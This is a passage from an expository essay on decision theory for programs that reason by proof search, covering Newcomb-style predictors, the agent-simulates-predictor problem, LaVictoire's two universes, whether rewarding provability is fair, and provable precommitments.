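The difficulty is serious when budgets are limited. If PrudentBot and the FairBot agent both have a budget of k, PrudentBot must prove in at most k symbols that the agent's k-symbol search fails against Empty. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof does not always fit. Their example is a program that cooperates if and only if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that it defects. No such proof can exist, since finding it would make the program cooperate, so the search fails and the program defects.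 If every failed search could be proved to fail within the same budget, there would be a short proof that this program defects, but no such proof exists.

Whether the proof PrudentBot needs is short enough depends on the open question about the length of consistency proofs. If the proof is short enough, then for large k the agent gets $1,000,000. If it isn't, the predictor leaves the $1,000,000 box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

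## When the agent can work out what the predictor concluded

The FairBot agent takes only the opaque box once it has proved that the box is full. An agent built to win as much money as possible would also consider taking both boxes. If it can work out whether the opaque box is full or empty, taking both seems to bring an extra $1,000 in either case.

The computer scientist Gary Drescher described the following problem, which Slepnev posted on LessWrong in 2011 under the name *agent simulates predictor*. Suppose the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It runs the predictor's code, finds the verdict and treats it as settled, so it takes both boxes whatever the verdict was. The predictor is too slow to run the agent, but it can follow the same short argument, which applies to either verdict. It therefore predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets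 $1,000. An agent too slow to run the predictor might have one-boxed and got $1,000,000.

The predictor makes no mistake in this scenario. Slepnev makes up for the predictor's lack of computing power by giving it stronger axioms, so that some facts about the agent have short proofs in the predictor's system but only long ones in the agent's. For example, the predictor could have an axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent, which the agent cannot prove.

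In Drescher's explanation, the agent does not regard the prediction as depending on its own computation, because it can deduce the prediction by simulating the predictor. The simulation gives the agent a complete record of the predictor's run, and that record ends the same way whether the agent supposes it will one-box or two-box. An outside observer would say that the prediction does depend on the agent's computation, since a different program in its place might have led to a different prediction.

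### An agent that looks for proofs about its payoffs

The argument can be made exact with a proof-searching agent. The version in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest:

```
def A():
    for payoff in [1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0]:
        for action in [1, 2]:
            if provable("if A() == action then U() == payoff"):
                return action
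    return 2
```

U is the world program, and the search fills in the current values of `action` and `payoff`. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions brings $1,001,000, then for a proof that one brings $1,000,000, and so on. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof. If it finds no proof, it two-boxes.

The order matters because an "if" statement with a false first part is true whatever follows. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, describes how this could mislead an agent that took proofs in any order. Suppose the first two it found were "if I one-box, I get $0" and "if I two-box, I get $1,000". It would two-box. The first statement would then be true because the agent does not one-box, but the agent would get $999,000 less than it could have by one-boxing. Writers on the subject call such proofs *spurious*.

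The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff." When it starts with the highest payoff, it acts on the first proof it finds. Acting makes the "if" part true, so the agent gets the payoff as long as the proof system is sound. It can still go wrong by failing to find a proof that one-boxing brings $1,000,000.

### Two cases with the proof systems swapped

Patrick LaVictoire, who wrote that post and is one of Barasz's co-authors, put this agent in two situations and got opposite results. Both involve PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is much stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound. In both situations the predictor uses the two-sided proof search described earlier and leaves the box empty by default.

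In the first case, the predictor searches all proofs in PA without a limit, and the agent searches ZFC for proofs up to some large length N. The agent's reasoning in ZFC runs as follows:

1. If I one-box, PA proves that I do, because my search ends and PA can trace it step by step.
2. PA is sound, so if I one-box, PA has no proof that I two-box.
3. So if I one-box, the predictor finds a proof of one-boxing and fills the box, and I get $1,000,000.

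This proof mentions N but does not have to write out N steps, so its length grows only with the number of digits in N, and it fits within the limit once N is large enough. The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. It finds none, because it would act on such a proof and no agent can get that sum from a sound predictor. It then finds the proof above and one-boxes. The agent's run can be traced in PA, so the predictor can prove that the agent one-boxes, and it fills the box.

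Line 2 requires the agent's system to prove the predictor's system sound. The predictor stops at the first proof that settles the choice, so the agent must rule out an earlier, mistaken proof of two-boxing. An agent that reasoned in PA could not take this step on its way to one-boxing, because the step would amount to proving PA's own consistency. If the predictor followed the proof rule and looked only for proofs of one-boxing, line 1 would be enough.

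In the second case, LaVictoire swaps the systems, so the predictor searches ZFC for proofs up to length N and the agent searches all proofs in PA. The agent is again idealised because its search is unlimited.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove whichever verdict it reaches.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing brings $1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes.
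3. If the box is empty, PA proves that two-boxing brings $1,000. It proves no higher payoff for either action, because the agent would act on that proof and not get the money. So the agent takes both boxes.

ZFC can verify these three lines in a short proof. The predictor finds a proof that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty.

| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
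| First case | ZFC, up to length N | PA, no limit | $1,000,000 |
| Second case | PA, no limit | ZFC, up to length N | $1,000 |

In the second case, perhaps the agent is right not to give up $1,000 on the basis of the predictor's proofs, since PA does not prove that ZFC is sound and the agent therefore has no guarantee that those proofs are true. Still, the agent proves "if I one-box, I get nothing" and does not prove "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000", even though the second statement describes what happens to programs that one-box in a way the predictor can verify.

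Trust alone would not be enough either. Suppose the agent used a system that proves ZFC sound, and kept its unlimited search. If the box were full, the agent would trace the predictor's run, prove that the box was full and take both boxes. But a sound predictor never fills the box for an agent that takes both, so the box must be empty. The agent learns this by tracing the run and takes both boxes for $1,000. The agent in the first case does well because it trusts the predictor and also cannot follow the predictor's unlimited search to its end.

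A follow-up, *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, removes the limits on proof length and gets the same two results. One side now uses ZFC with a halting oracle. The other uses PA together with every true statement that some checkable property holds for all numbers, and it has a second-level oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that consult a halting oracle. ZFC proves this extended version of PA sound. The agent one-boxes when it has ZFC and two-boxes when the predictor does. The results therefore do not depend on how one measures proofs.

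### If the predictor looks only for proofs of one-boxing

The predictor in these cases searches for proofs of both choices. When lackofcheese proposed that it search only for a proof of one-boxing, Slepnev expected the proof-searching agent to still two-box. The second case supports this, because its first line relies only on the predictor's search ending, and a one-sided search with a length limit also ends. Slepnev added that FairBot-style cooperation would require the agent to use only one-sided searches too.

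lackofcheese answered that it should be enough for the predictor to have a short proof that the agent one-boxes whenever the box is full. Löb's theorem would do the rest, as it does for an agent that copies the forecast.

That is correct, but the proof-searching agent gives the predictor no such proof, because it takes both boxes if it proves that the million is there. lackofcheese seems to have seen this, and ended by saying that "you just need the agent to not be stupid". The suggestion is right that a successful agent has to guarantee that it would leave the $1,000 behind even after working out that the million was there, but it includes no reason why an agent that maximises its payoff would offer that guarantee.

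### Predictors with a time limit

In 2012 Slepnev posed a related puzzle, the *limited predictor problem*. It uses the kind of predictor described earlier, which runs the agent for at most N steps and leaves the box empty if the agent has not finished by then. The agent therefore has to decide to one-box within N steps.

An agent with a halting oracle can easily work out what the predictor concluded. Slepnev's 2011 agent uses the oracle for all its difficult computation. The oracle answers immediately, so the agent can prove an upper limit on its own running time. If that limit is below N and the predictor can follow the oracle calls, the agent proves that the prediction will be right, and one-boxes.

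Without an oracle, exhaustive proof search fails if N is large and *algorithmically random*, which means that no program much shorter than N can produce it. Suppose N is a random number of 100 binary digits, around 10³⁰. The predictor's code has to contain those 100 digits, because there is no shorter way to specify N. A proof about the world program has to quote the program, including the predictor, so the proof is more than 100 digits long. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, which is more than N, so an agent that tries strings in order of length uses up its N steps before it reaches the first proof that could help, and the predictor stops watching and leaves the box empty.

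Raising N does not help, because each additional digit doubles both the time limit and the number of strings the agent has to try.

If N is large but has a short definition, such as a tower of powers, the proof can also be short. Slepnev's agent for this situation first looks for proofs that connect its actions with payoffs. If the longest of these has length L, it then searches up to length 10ᴸ for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. This second search guards against spurious proofs, as the corresponding rule does in his 2011 agent. The agent's total running time is at most g(L), which depends only on L and is roughly 10 to the power 10ᴸ. The agent reasons explicitly about this limit, and it gets the million whenever N is larger than g(L), where L is the length of the proof that one-boxing pays.

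An agent of this kind chooses its running time as well as its action. Slepnev suggested that programs could in principle also choose other facts about themselves, such as how much memory they use. The limited predictor problem is a simple case because finishing sooner with the same answer never does harm.

The difficulty with random N comes from how the agent reaches its decision. One-boxing itself takes almost no time, so the one-line program `return 1` gets the million for practically every N. An agent might also avoid the problem by copying the world program's text straight into its proofs instead of arriving at it by trial and error.

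### Ignoring long proofs

If thinking for too long costs the agent $999,000, the natural remedy is to think less. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed that the agent should consider the length of its own proofs. It could prove that acting on any proof above a certain length brings only $1,000, and would then prefer a shorter proof that brings $1,000,000. Nesov answered that finding a long proof does no harm, since the agent could disregard it. The harm comes from acting on it, and the decision rules of the time gave the agent no way to refrain. Slepnev agreed that he would like a theory that did this automatically, and said that his own had no concept of "stop thinking".

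This also explains why updateless decision theory, at least in Slepnev's version, does not solve the problem. The theory's supporters want the agent to choose as if it had not yet learned what is in the box. But the program finds no proof that one-boxing leads to a forecast of one-boxing, because it does not know that it will use only a small part of its computing resources before it decides.

A fixed early deadline would be enough to solve this one problem. Suppose the predictor spends a time T₁ searching for a proof of one-boxing in PA+1, and the agent, which reasons in PA, always stops after a much shorter time T₀. The agent can then reason that if it one-boxes, its run is short enough for the predictor to find a proof that it one-boxes, so the box will be full. It does not need to know that PA+1 is sound, only that the predictor will find the proof. It therefore one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

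But the same agent also stops after T₀ in every other problem, including those where thinking longer would help. To choose its own stopping time, it would have to find a moment early enough for it to prove that the predictor could still verify its choice, and late enough for it to prove that the predictor's search yields nothing false. Without the second proof, it cannot rule out that waiting would get it the money in both boxes. The bounded form of Löb's theorem makes it unlikely that any moment satisfies both conditions.

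### Declining to simulate the predictor

Vladimir_Nesov proposed that the agent should keep itself from learning the predictor's forecast. He assumed a predictor that tries to prove the agent will one-box and otherwise forecasts two-boxing. The agent starts with what he called a *diagonal step*. It searches for proofs for M steps, and if it finds a proof that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it two-boxes. That would make a sound predictor's forecast false, which cannot happen, so the agent never finds such a proof within M steps. It may still be able to prove "if I one-box, the predictor forecasts one-boxing", which is all it needs to decide.

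Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply forecast two-boxing for an agent with this threat in its code. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, objected that a record of the predictor's run is a proof of its forecast. If the agent searches all proofs up to a sufficient length, it will find that record, and the diagonal step can prevent this only by making the predictor forecast something else. Nesov replied that M is very small compared with what the agent could do. The agent finds the conditional proof early, decides, and never reaches the record.

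The contrary agent of the previous section carries the same threat, and it gets the million only if its search is short enough compared with the predictor's. The same constraint applies to Nesov's agent, so much depends on M. Nesov expected that a small M "might make the agent simple enough" for the predictor, but he did not prove it, and he listed proving that both sides one-box as an open problem.

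Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world program to avoid predicting, since the program has no labels. Nesov tentatively answered that the agent could try to keep all sorts of facts unpredictable on their own but predictable given its choice. He thought this might be a good definition of what it means to control those facts. He acknowledged that he had no complete procedure.

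### Choosing a policy after little thought

The most developed remedy replaces proofs with probabilities. abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, starts from a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a market in which simulated traders bet on which statements are true. Let Pₙ be the state of this market after n rounds. The agent has time for n rounds but makes its main decision much earlier, after f(n) rounds, where f(n) might be the logarithm of n. The procedure is this:

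1. Run the inductor for f(n) rounds.
2. Use these early probabilities to estimate the expected payoff of each available policy. A policy is a program that takes the later market state Pₙ as input and returns an action.
3. Pick the policy with the highest estimate, or occasionally a random one, so that the inductor can learn what the others would bring.
4. Run the inductor for the full n rounds, give Pₙ to the policy and do what it returns.

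With f(n) = log₂ n, an agent with time for a million rounds would pick its policy after about 20. The remaining rounds can still affect what it does, but only as the policy prescribes.

In agent simulates predictor, the predictor has time for g(n) rounds, fewer than n, so the agent can eventually work out exactly what the predictor concluded. But if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can follow the computation that picks the agent's policy. When the agent picks its policy, it doesn't yet know the predictor's verdict. It considers a full box more likely if its policy is to one-box, so it picks that policy. Under this policy, it leaves the $1,000 behind even after it learns that the box is full.

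The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box when it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent does best to one-box with a probability just above 0.95, which earns nearly $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor puts in money in proportion to its confidence, the agent does best to always one-box. Unlike the earlier constructions, this construction does not need the predictor to have stronger axioms, because a logical inductor with enough time learns to trust the output of stronger proof systems. The same ability gives the agent a chance to act early enough for the predictor to follow but late enough to know that the predictor is reliable, which proof search probably could not do.

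abramdemski nevertheless calls the method "a dirty trick", mainly because nothing in it determines f. If the agent picks its policy too early, its beliefs are still chaotic and it may pick something absurd. If it picks too late, it already knows the verdict and two-boxes. The results hold only in the limit of large n and say nothing about how to choose f for an actual agent facing an actual predictor.

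He gives an example in which the information may arrive too soon for any f. Somebody builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if its code shows that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it picks its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it plants the flowers. If its starting beliefs include sense data or axioms about itself, it can infer from the start that it exists, so it has no reason to plant them.

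In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could find and settle such problems at the beginning. abramdemski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise them. Years later, Richard Ngo suggested adding a level, in which a state from round f(f(n)) decides how to use the one from round f(n). Martín Soto answered that more levels protect better against learning too much, but also give more control to a very early and therefore foolish state. He thought that no general solution could exist, because it would require knowing in advance which information to take into account.

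The agent also cannot change its policy after picking it, even if further thought would reveal a better one. A clever policy might imitate better ones, but the method does not ensure this.

Finally, no choice of f seems to solve the following problem. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses while making one of its occasional random choices, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the early market state has a proof that crossing brings 0. Then the best policy is to stay, so the agent crosses only when it chooses at random, and in that case crossing does bring 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it concludes that crossing brings 0, and from then on it crosses only when it chooses at random. A slower-growing f only makes the agent find this argument later. Paul Christiano doubted in the comments that the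 argument works for a logical inductor, and abramdemski, who had not checked the proof in detail, agreed that it needed closer examination.

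## Is it fair to reward provability?

Under the proof rule, one program can receive $1,000,000 and another $0, even though both one-box. Some writers on decision theory would call that unfair because they think a problem fairly tests a decision theory only if it rewards what an agent does, regardless of how the agent is written.

The condition exists because anybody can invent a problem that makes a given theory look good or bad. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine an agent that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically. The rule is absurd, but agents that follow it get rich if a predictor pays them and nobody else. The LessWrong user drnickbone describes the opposite case, in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for any agent that runs one particular theory and fills it for everyone else. Agents that run the theory get at most $1,000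 whatever they choose, so their low winnings aren't evidence that they chose badly.

### Extensional problems

Benja Fallenstein put the condition into a formula. Let A be the statement that one agent one-boxes and B the statement that another agent does. Let P(A) state that the first agent gets a certain outcome, such as $1,000,000, and P(B) that the second agent gets it. The problem is *extensional* if, for every outcome,

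(A ↔ B) → (P(A) ↔ P(B)).

In words, any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The problem is *provably extensional* if the laws that □ obeys in PA imply the formula for arbitrary A and B.

Slepnev's original world program meets this condition. An agent gets $1,000,000 if and only if it one-boxes, so P(A) is A, and the formula becomes (A ↔ B) → (A ↔ B). The same is true of every problem in which the world program runs the agent without checking what PA can prove about it.

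Under the proof rule, an agent gets the million if it one-boxes and PA proves that it does, so P(A) is A ∧ □A. Suppose one agent always one-boxes and another one-boxes if and only if PA is consistent. Both one-box, but the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets $0, because by Gödel's second theorem PA does not prove its own consistency if it is consistent. For the problem to be provably extensional, PA would have to prove that if it is consistent, then it proves its own consistency. This conditional is false by the same theorem, so PA, being sound, does not prove it.

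The proof rule is still much less arbitrary than a rule that singles out agents that choose alphabetically. If PA can prove that two agents act alike, it proves that one of them one-boxes exactly when it proves that the other does. A predictor with an unlimited search therefore pays both the same, whatever programming language they use and however long they take to run. A predictor with a limited budget may pay them differently. For example, PA can prove that the program that counts down from a trillion does the same as `return 1`, but a small budget may be enough to verify only `return 1`.

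Strictly applied, the definition of fairness also excludes the usual Newcomb problem with human choosers, because a predictor that is right 99% of the time leaves the box empty for one in a hundred one-boxers. One could compare average payoffs instead, which works if the predictor is equally likely to be wrong about every one-boxer. But under the proof rule, the predictor is wrong about the same programs every time.

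### What extensionality guarantees

In an extensional problem, each action has a fixed payoff, whichever agent takes it. An agent that knows these payoffs only has to pick the action with the highest one. Fallenstein used this to prove a result about the proof-searching agent that goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, lets this agent get the best outcome open to any agent. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier proved a version for proofs of limited length.

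The axiom states each action's payoff. From it, the agent can prove that the best action brings the highest payoff. Soundness again rules out a proof of anything higher, so the agent takes that action. The theorem doesn't show how the agent could get the axiom, but it means that any failure on such a problem comes from missing information.

Another of Fallenstein's examples shows why the word "provably" matters. In Newcomb's terms, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 unless PA proves that the agent does not one-box, in which case it pays nothing. Two-boxing always pays $1,000. Since PA is sound, it never proves that a one-boxer two-boxes, so every one-boxer gets the million. The problem is therefore extensional, but PA can't prove this because it can't prove that everything it proves about the agent is true.

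The proof-searching agent two-boxes in this problem if it reasons in PA. Suppose PA proved "if I one-box, I get nothing". The agent can always prove that two-boxing pays $1,000, so it one-boxes only if it finds a proof that one-boxing pays at least as much. These two proofs about one-boxing would together prove that the agent does not one-box, and one-boxing would then pay nothing. So if "if I one-box, I get nothing" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it. The agent therefore gets $1,000, while a program that one-boxes unconditionally gets $1,000,000. The agent would also get $1,000,000 if it searched for proofs in PA+1.

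### LaVictoire's two universes

Without extensionality, extra axioms may not be enough. LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, found two simple problems that no agent of a certain kind can both win. Each has a good and a bad outcome, and the $1,000 plays no part:

- In universe 1, the agent gets the prize if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes there.
- In universe 2, the agent gets the prize if and only if PA proves that it two-boxes there.

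A program that always one-boxes wins in universe 1, and a program that always two-boxes wins in universe 2. An agent that wins in both has to behave differently in each, and PA has to be able to prove both choices.

The theorem concerns agents that learn about their universe only through provability. Such an agent may ask whether PA proves "if I one-box, I get the prize" and combine the answers to many such questions, but every reference to the universe must appear inside a □. An agent that uses extra axioms still belongs to this class, since "PA with the added axiom X proves Y" means the same as □(X → Y).

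LaVictoire first proves the lemma that if PA is inconsistent, the agent takes the same action in both universes. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the answer to each of the agent's questions would be "yes". The universe affects the agent only through these answers, which would be the same in both universes. This reasoning is simple enough to formalize in PA, so PA proves the lemma.

Now suppose that an agent wins in both universes.

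1. PA proves that the agent one-boxes in universe 1, because it wins there.
2. PA proves that the agent two-boxes in universe 2, because it wins there too.
3. So PA proves that the agent acts differently in the two universes.
4. By the lemma, an inconsistent PA would mean that the agent acts the same in both. So PA proves that it is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent.

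Since PA is in fact consistent, no such agent exists.

A simple agent of this kind one-boxes if PA proves that one-boxing brings the prize, and otherwise two-boxes. In universe 1 it finds the proof and wins. In universe 2 it finds no proof, so it two-boxes. This is the right choice, but the agent gets no prize, because it two-boxes only after an unlimited search fails, and PA can't prove that the search fails.

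### Programs that win in both universes

Programs outside LaVictoire's class can win both problems. The two examples below come neither from LaVictoire nor from any other source, but they can be checked against his definitions. The first program receives the text of the problem and compares it with two stored texts:

```
def A(problem):
    if problem == TEXT_OF_UNIVERSE_1:
        return 1
    if problem == TEXT_OF_UNIVERSE_2:
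        return 2
    return 2
```

In universe 1, the first comparison succeeds and the program returns 1. PA can verify these few steps, so it proves that the program one-boxes. In universe 2, PA proves in the same way that the program two-boxes. The lemma does not apply, because the program reads the problem directly and would still distinguish the universes if PA were inconsistent.

This program is as brittle as CliqueBot. If somebody adds a comment to the text of universe 1, the program no longer recognises that universe, so it two-boxes and loses. An agent in LaVictoire's class would be unaffected, since PA can prove the comment makes no difference.

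The second example is less of a trick. Suppose an agent searches for proofs only up to some large length, while the predictor's search is unlimited. The agent looks first for a proof that one-boxing brings the prize, then for a proof that two-boxing does, and acts on the first it finds. Its run always ends, so PA can prove whatever the agent does, even if one of the searches fails. In universe 1, the agent can therefore prove "if I one-box, PA proves it, and I get the prize", and it one-boxes. In universe 2, there is no proof that one-boxing brings the prize, because the agent would act on it and get nothing. The agent then proves that two-boxing brings the prize, two-boxes and gets it.

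So LaVictoire's theorem shows that an agent cannot earn both the reward for provable one-boxing and the reward for provable two-boxing if its choice may depend on the failure of an unbounded search. It does not show that the two rewards are incompatible in general. Real programs have to stop searching at some point, though a predictor with limited computing power may still be unable to prove what they will do.

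### "Evil" problems

Extensionality does not guarantee that one theory is best at every problem. drnickbone showed this with examples aimed at timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky that recommends one-boxing. In the first example, whichever agent is actually choosing, the predictor simulates an agent that runs timeless decision theory in this same problem, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes.

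An agent that runs the theory knows that the simulated agent will choose as it does, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If the open box held $999,000 instead of $1,000, the other agents would get almost twice as much as the one that runs the theory. Yet the problem is extensional, because the opaque box is full for everyone and each action pays the same no matter who takes it.

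Fallenstein generalised the construction to any theory T that learns about its problem through provability. The world program computes what T would do in this problem, then gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does the same and the best outcome to any agent that does something else. T therefore always gets the second-best outcome, while a one-line program that gives a different answer gets the best. Fallenstein calls such problems "evil".

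This is compatible with Fallenstein's positive result that, for each extensional problem, some version of the proof-searching agent does as well as possible. This holds even for a problem designed to defeat a weaker version. But each version has an evil problem that defeats it, so no single version does as well as possible on every extensional problem.

Tossing a coin helps against an evil problem with two options, if the world program cannot predict the toss. It helps much less in drnickbone's second example, which has ten boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box that an agent running timeless decision theory is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. That agent does best by choosing each box with probability 1/10. The million then goes into box 1, where an agent that uses a different theory can collect it.

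These problems probably don't reveal a defect in the theories. The rival wins because it can finish a calculation that includes the victim's whole deliberation, and the victim cannot finish that calculation before it has decided. The victim might do equally well if someone told it what the rival had worked out. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar game, in which somebody punishes every agent that acts like a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent that follows their theory. They think this is intuitively unfair to Fiona and that one should compare her score with a rival's score in a game aimed at the rival. But they don't know how to turn one game into the other in general.

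Fallenstein also considers judging an agent by what it would have got if it had chosen otherwise. On an evil problem, the victim would have got the second-best outcome either way, so it made no mistake. Under the proof rule, the consistency agent did make a mistake by this standard, because it got $0 and would have got $1,000 by two-boxing. But that mistake is not why it failed to get the million.

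### Lewis's reply

Philosophers argued about the fairness of Newcomb's problem long before anyone wrote it as a program. One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so clever, they aren't rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational" and the million was already out of reach by the time they chose. He draws on Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who pointed out that a good predictor of behavior can arrange for irrational people to end up richer.

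*Riches and Rationality* presents the two-boxer's point in a dialogue. Erica one-boxes, Chloe two-boxes, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Chloe protests that comparing their winnings is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her.

Chloe's standard can also be applied to programs under the proof rule:

| Agent | Money in the two boxes | Money taken | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
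| Provable cooperator | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Unproved cooperator | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Defector | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

By this measure the two cooperators did equally badly, and the first deserves no credit for its extra million. But one-boxers reject the measure because it holds the contents of the boxes fixed while the choice varies, as causal decision theory does when it evaluates options.

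Lewis was more cautious than the phrase about the irrational suggests. He concluded that one-boxers did not have to accept that a predictor could enrich the irrational. His example was a predictor that fills the box if it foresees whichever choice evidential decision theory calls irrational. This set-up contradicts itself. If one-boxing is the irrational choice, then it is strong evidence of a full box, which makes it rational by the evidential standard. The same is true if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If the two choices were tied, the predictor would never fill the box, so two-boxing would be better by $1,000 and they would not be tied.

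A predictor can leave evidential reasoners poorer than others only by surprising them. Lewis called the dispute a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) likewise defends the view that the argument from riches does not settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

The $0 payoff under the proof rule fits Lewis's analysis. An agent that follows evidential decision theory gets $0 only if it wrongly expected the predictor to prove it would cooperate. If it had known the predictor would find no proof, it would have taken both boxes.

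### The fairness condition in functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing with a third theory, functional decision theory. An agent following it treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, given that an accurate predictor has in effect evaluated the same function. They reply to Lewis that calling one-boxing irrational assumes what is in dispute. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem. They believe their theory does at least as well as its rivals on all such problems, though they say nobody has yet defined fairness precisely.

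In their view, Newcomb's predictor is fair because it rewards anyone who one-boxes "predictably", whatever the reason or method. A predictor that runs the agent can predict every one-boxer, so requiring predictability excludes none of them. Under the proof rule, how a program reaches its choice can determine whether the predictor finds a proof, so the method matters.

Their own defence of the condition complicates this, because it distinguishes an agent's decision procedure, which the agent arguably doesn't control, from its action, which it does. Provability is mostly a property of the procedure. This leaves a defender of functional decision theory with a problem either way. If payoffs may depend only on actions, the proof rule is unfair, and success under it is no evidence for the theory. If being predictable counts as part of an agent's behaviour, the rule may be fair, but then some agents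 that choose exactly as the theory recommends still fail a fair test. The same doubt applies to the agent simulates predictor problem, and Chris_Leong asks in the title of a LessWrong post whether that problem is "fair".

The forum essay *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that critics hold functional decision theory to a standard they would not apply to any other theory, and that those who object to the idea of fair problems overlook arguments from symmetry. But if the theory's supporters can exclude as unfair every problem in which it does badly, its record on the remaining problems means little.

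The proof rule also weakens two of Lewis's defenses of two-boxing. He argued that the predictor rewards irrationality, by which he meant one-boxing, but under this rule one-boxers that the predictor cannot prove will one-box get less than any two-boxer. He also argued that he never had a choice about the million, but a programmer who writes the agent before the predictor reads it does have that choice. Under causal decision theory, the programmer should write a provable one-boxer if the predictor is likely enough to verify it.

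Two-boxers can accept that it is rational to submit a program that provably cooperates and still call the program's later choice irrational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives the example of a demon that tortures anyone whose reasoning ability exceeds a low threshold. Everyone has reason to want to fall below the threshold, but their reasoning would still be bad. The philosopher David Gauthier held that if a disposition is worth having, acting on it is rational, and Derek Parfit argued against him. The proof rule doesn't settle their dispute, because both can agree on which program to submit.

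### Predictability as a skill

One can also defend the proof rule by rejecting the idea that only actions should count. An agent whose source code others can read affects them through what they can work out about it, as well as through what it does. Critch concluded from his example of two FairBots in separate rooms that we have to rethink what it means for an algorithm with transparent source code to decide optimally. If so, reasoning in a way others can follow is part of deciding well, and a test that rewards it measures something useful.

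This defence is plausible for a program that one-boxes after a trillion pointless steps, because its author could easily have left them out. The limited-search agent in LaVictoire's universes also supports the defence, since it does better than its unlimited counterpart by making sure that PA can prove what it will choose.

Rewarding provability is harder to defend when the result depends on which predictor the agent faces. An agent that one-boxes if and only if PA is consistent gets nothing from a predictor that uses PA and the million from one that uses PA+1, though its skill is the same in both cases. Similarly, a predictor with a small proof budget withholds the million from some agents that it would reward if it had a larger one. Every sound checker that always gives an answer misses some cooperators, so no choice of axioms and budget removes the problem.

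How much this matters depends on what the test is meant to compare. The original complaint concerned decision theories, but the predictor judges programs, and a theory can usually be written as many programs. A tester could let the supporters of each theory submit the clearest program that follows it. A theory that recommends one-boxing would then lose the million only if none of its programs could be proved to one-box within the budget. This could well happen to theories that require long searches, but the result would no longer depend on accidents of coding.

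## Why agents gain from commitments that can be proved

So far a programmer has decided which program faces the predictor. An agent that can edit its own code can make the same decision for itself, provided it acts in time. Events then happen in this order:

1. The agent may replace its code with any other program.
2. The predictor reads the code as it now stands and fills the opaque box if it can prove that this code one-boxes.
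3. The code runs and takes one box or both.

Causal decision theory recommends different actions at steps 1 and 3. At step 1, the code the agent leaves in place will cause the opaque box to be full or empty, so a causal decision theorist should pay up to $999,000 to become a one-boxer that the predictor is sure to verify. At step 3 the contents are fixed, so an agent that still follows the theory takes both boxes. Resolving at step 1 to one-box later doesn't help, because the predictor reads the code and the code still two-boxes.

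The same reversal occurs in the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses this case with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Causal decision theory treats the probability p that the other copy cooperates as fixed, so it values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, and recommends defecting. This is good advice for a programmer who can still change one copy after the copying, but bad advice for one writing the code beforehand, because both copies will do the same thing and mutual cooperation yields 2 instead of 1.

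The date of the inspection also limits how a causal agent will rewrite itself. Suppose one predictor copied the agent's code on Monday, another will read it on Wednesday, and the agent can edit itself on Tuesday. The best program by causal standards two-boxes against the first predictor and one-boxes against the second, because nothing the agent does on Tuesday can affect what the first predictor put in its box on Monday. The agent collects $1,000 from the first and $1,000,000 from the second. An agent whose Monday code already guaranteed that it would one-box against both could have collected $2,000,000, but by Tuesday a causal agent has no reason to adopt that code.

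Evidential agents can also gain from binding themselves. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can read the agent's code and knows whether there is a scandal, sends a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse, and not otherwise. Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. An agent that pays when asked loses $100.2 million on average (0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150), while one that refuses loses $0.6 million. An evidential agent should therefore bind itself to refuse before the researcher reads its code.

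### What the commitment needs

A *provable precommitment* is a binding restriction on an agent's later choice that another party can verify by proof. The order of events determines which properties the commitment must have.

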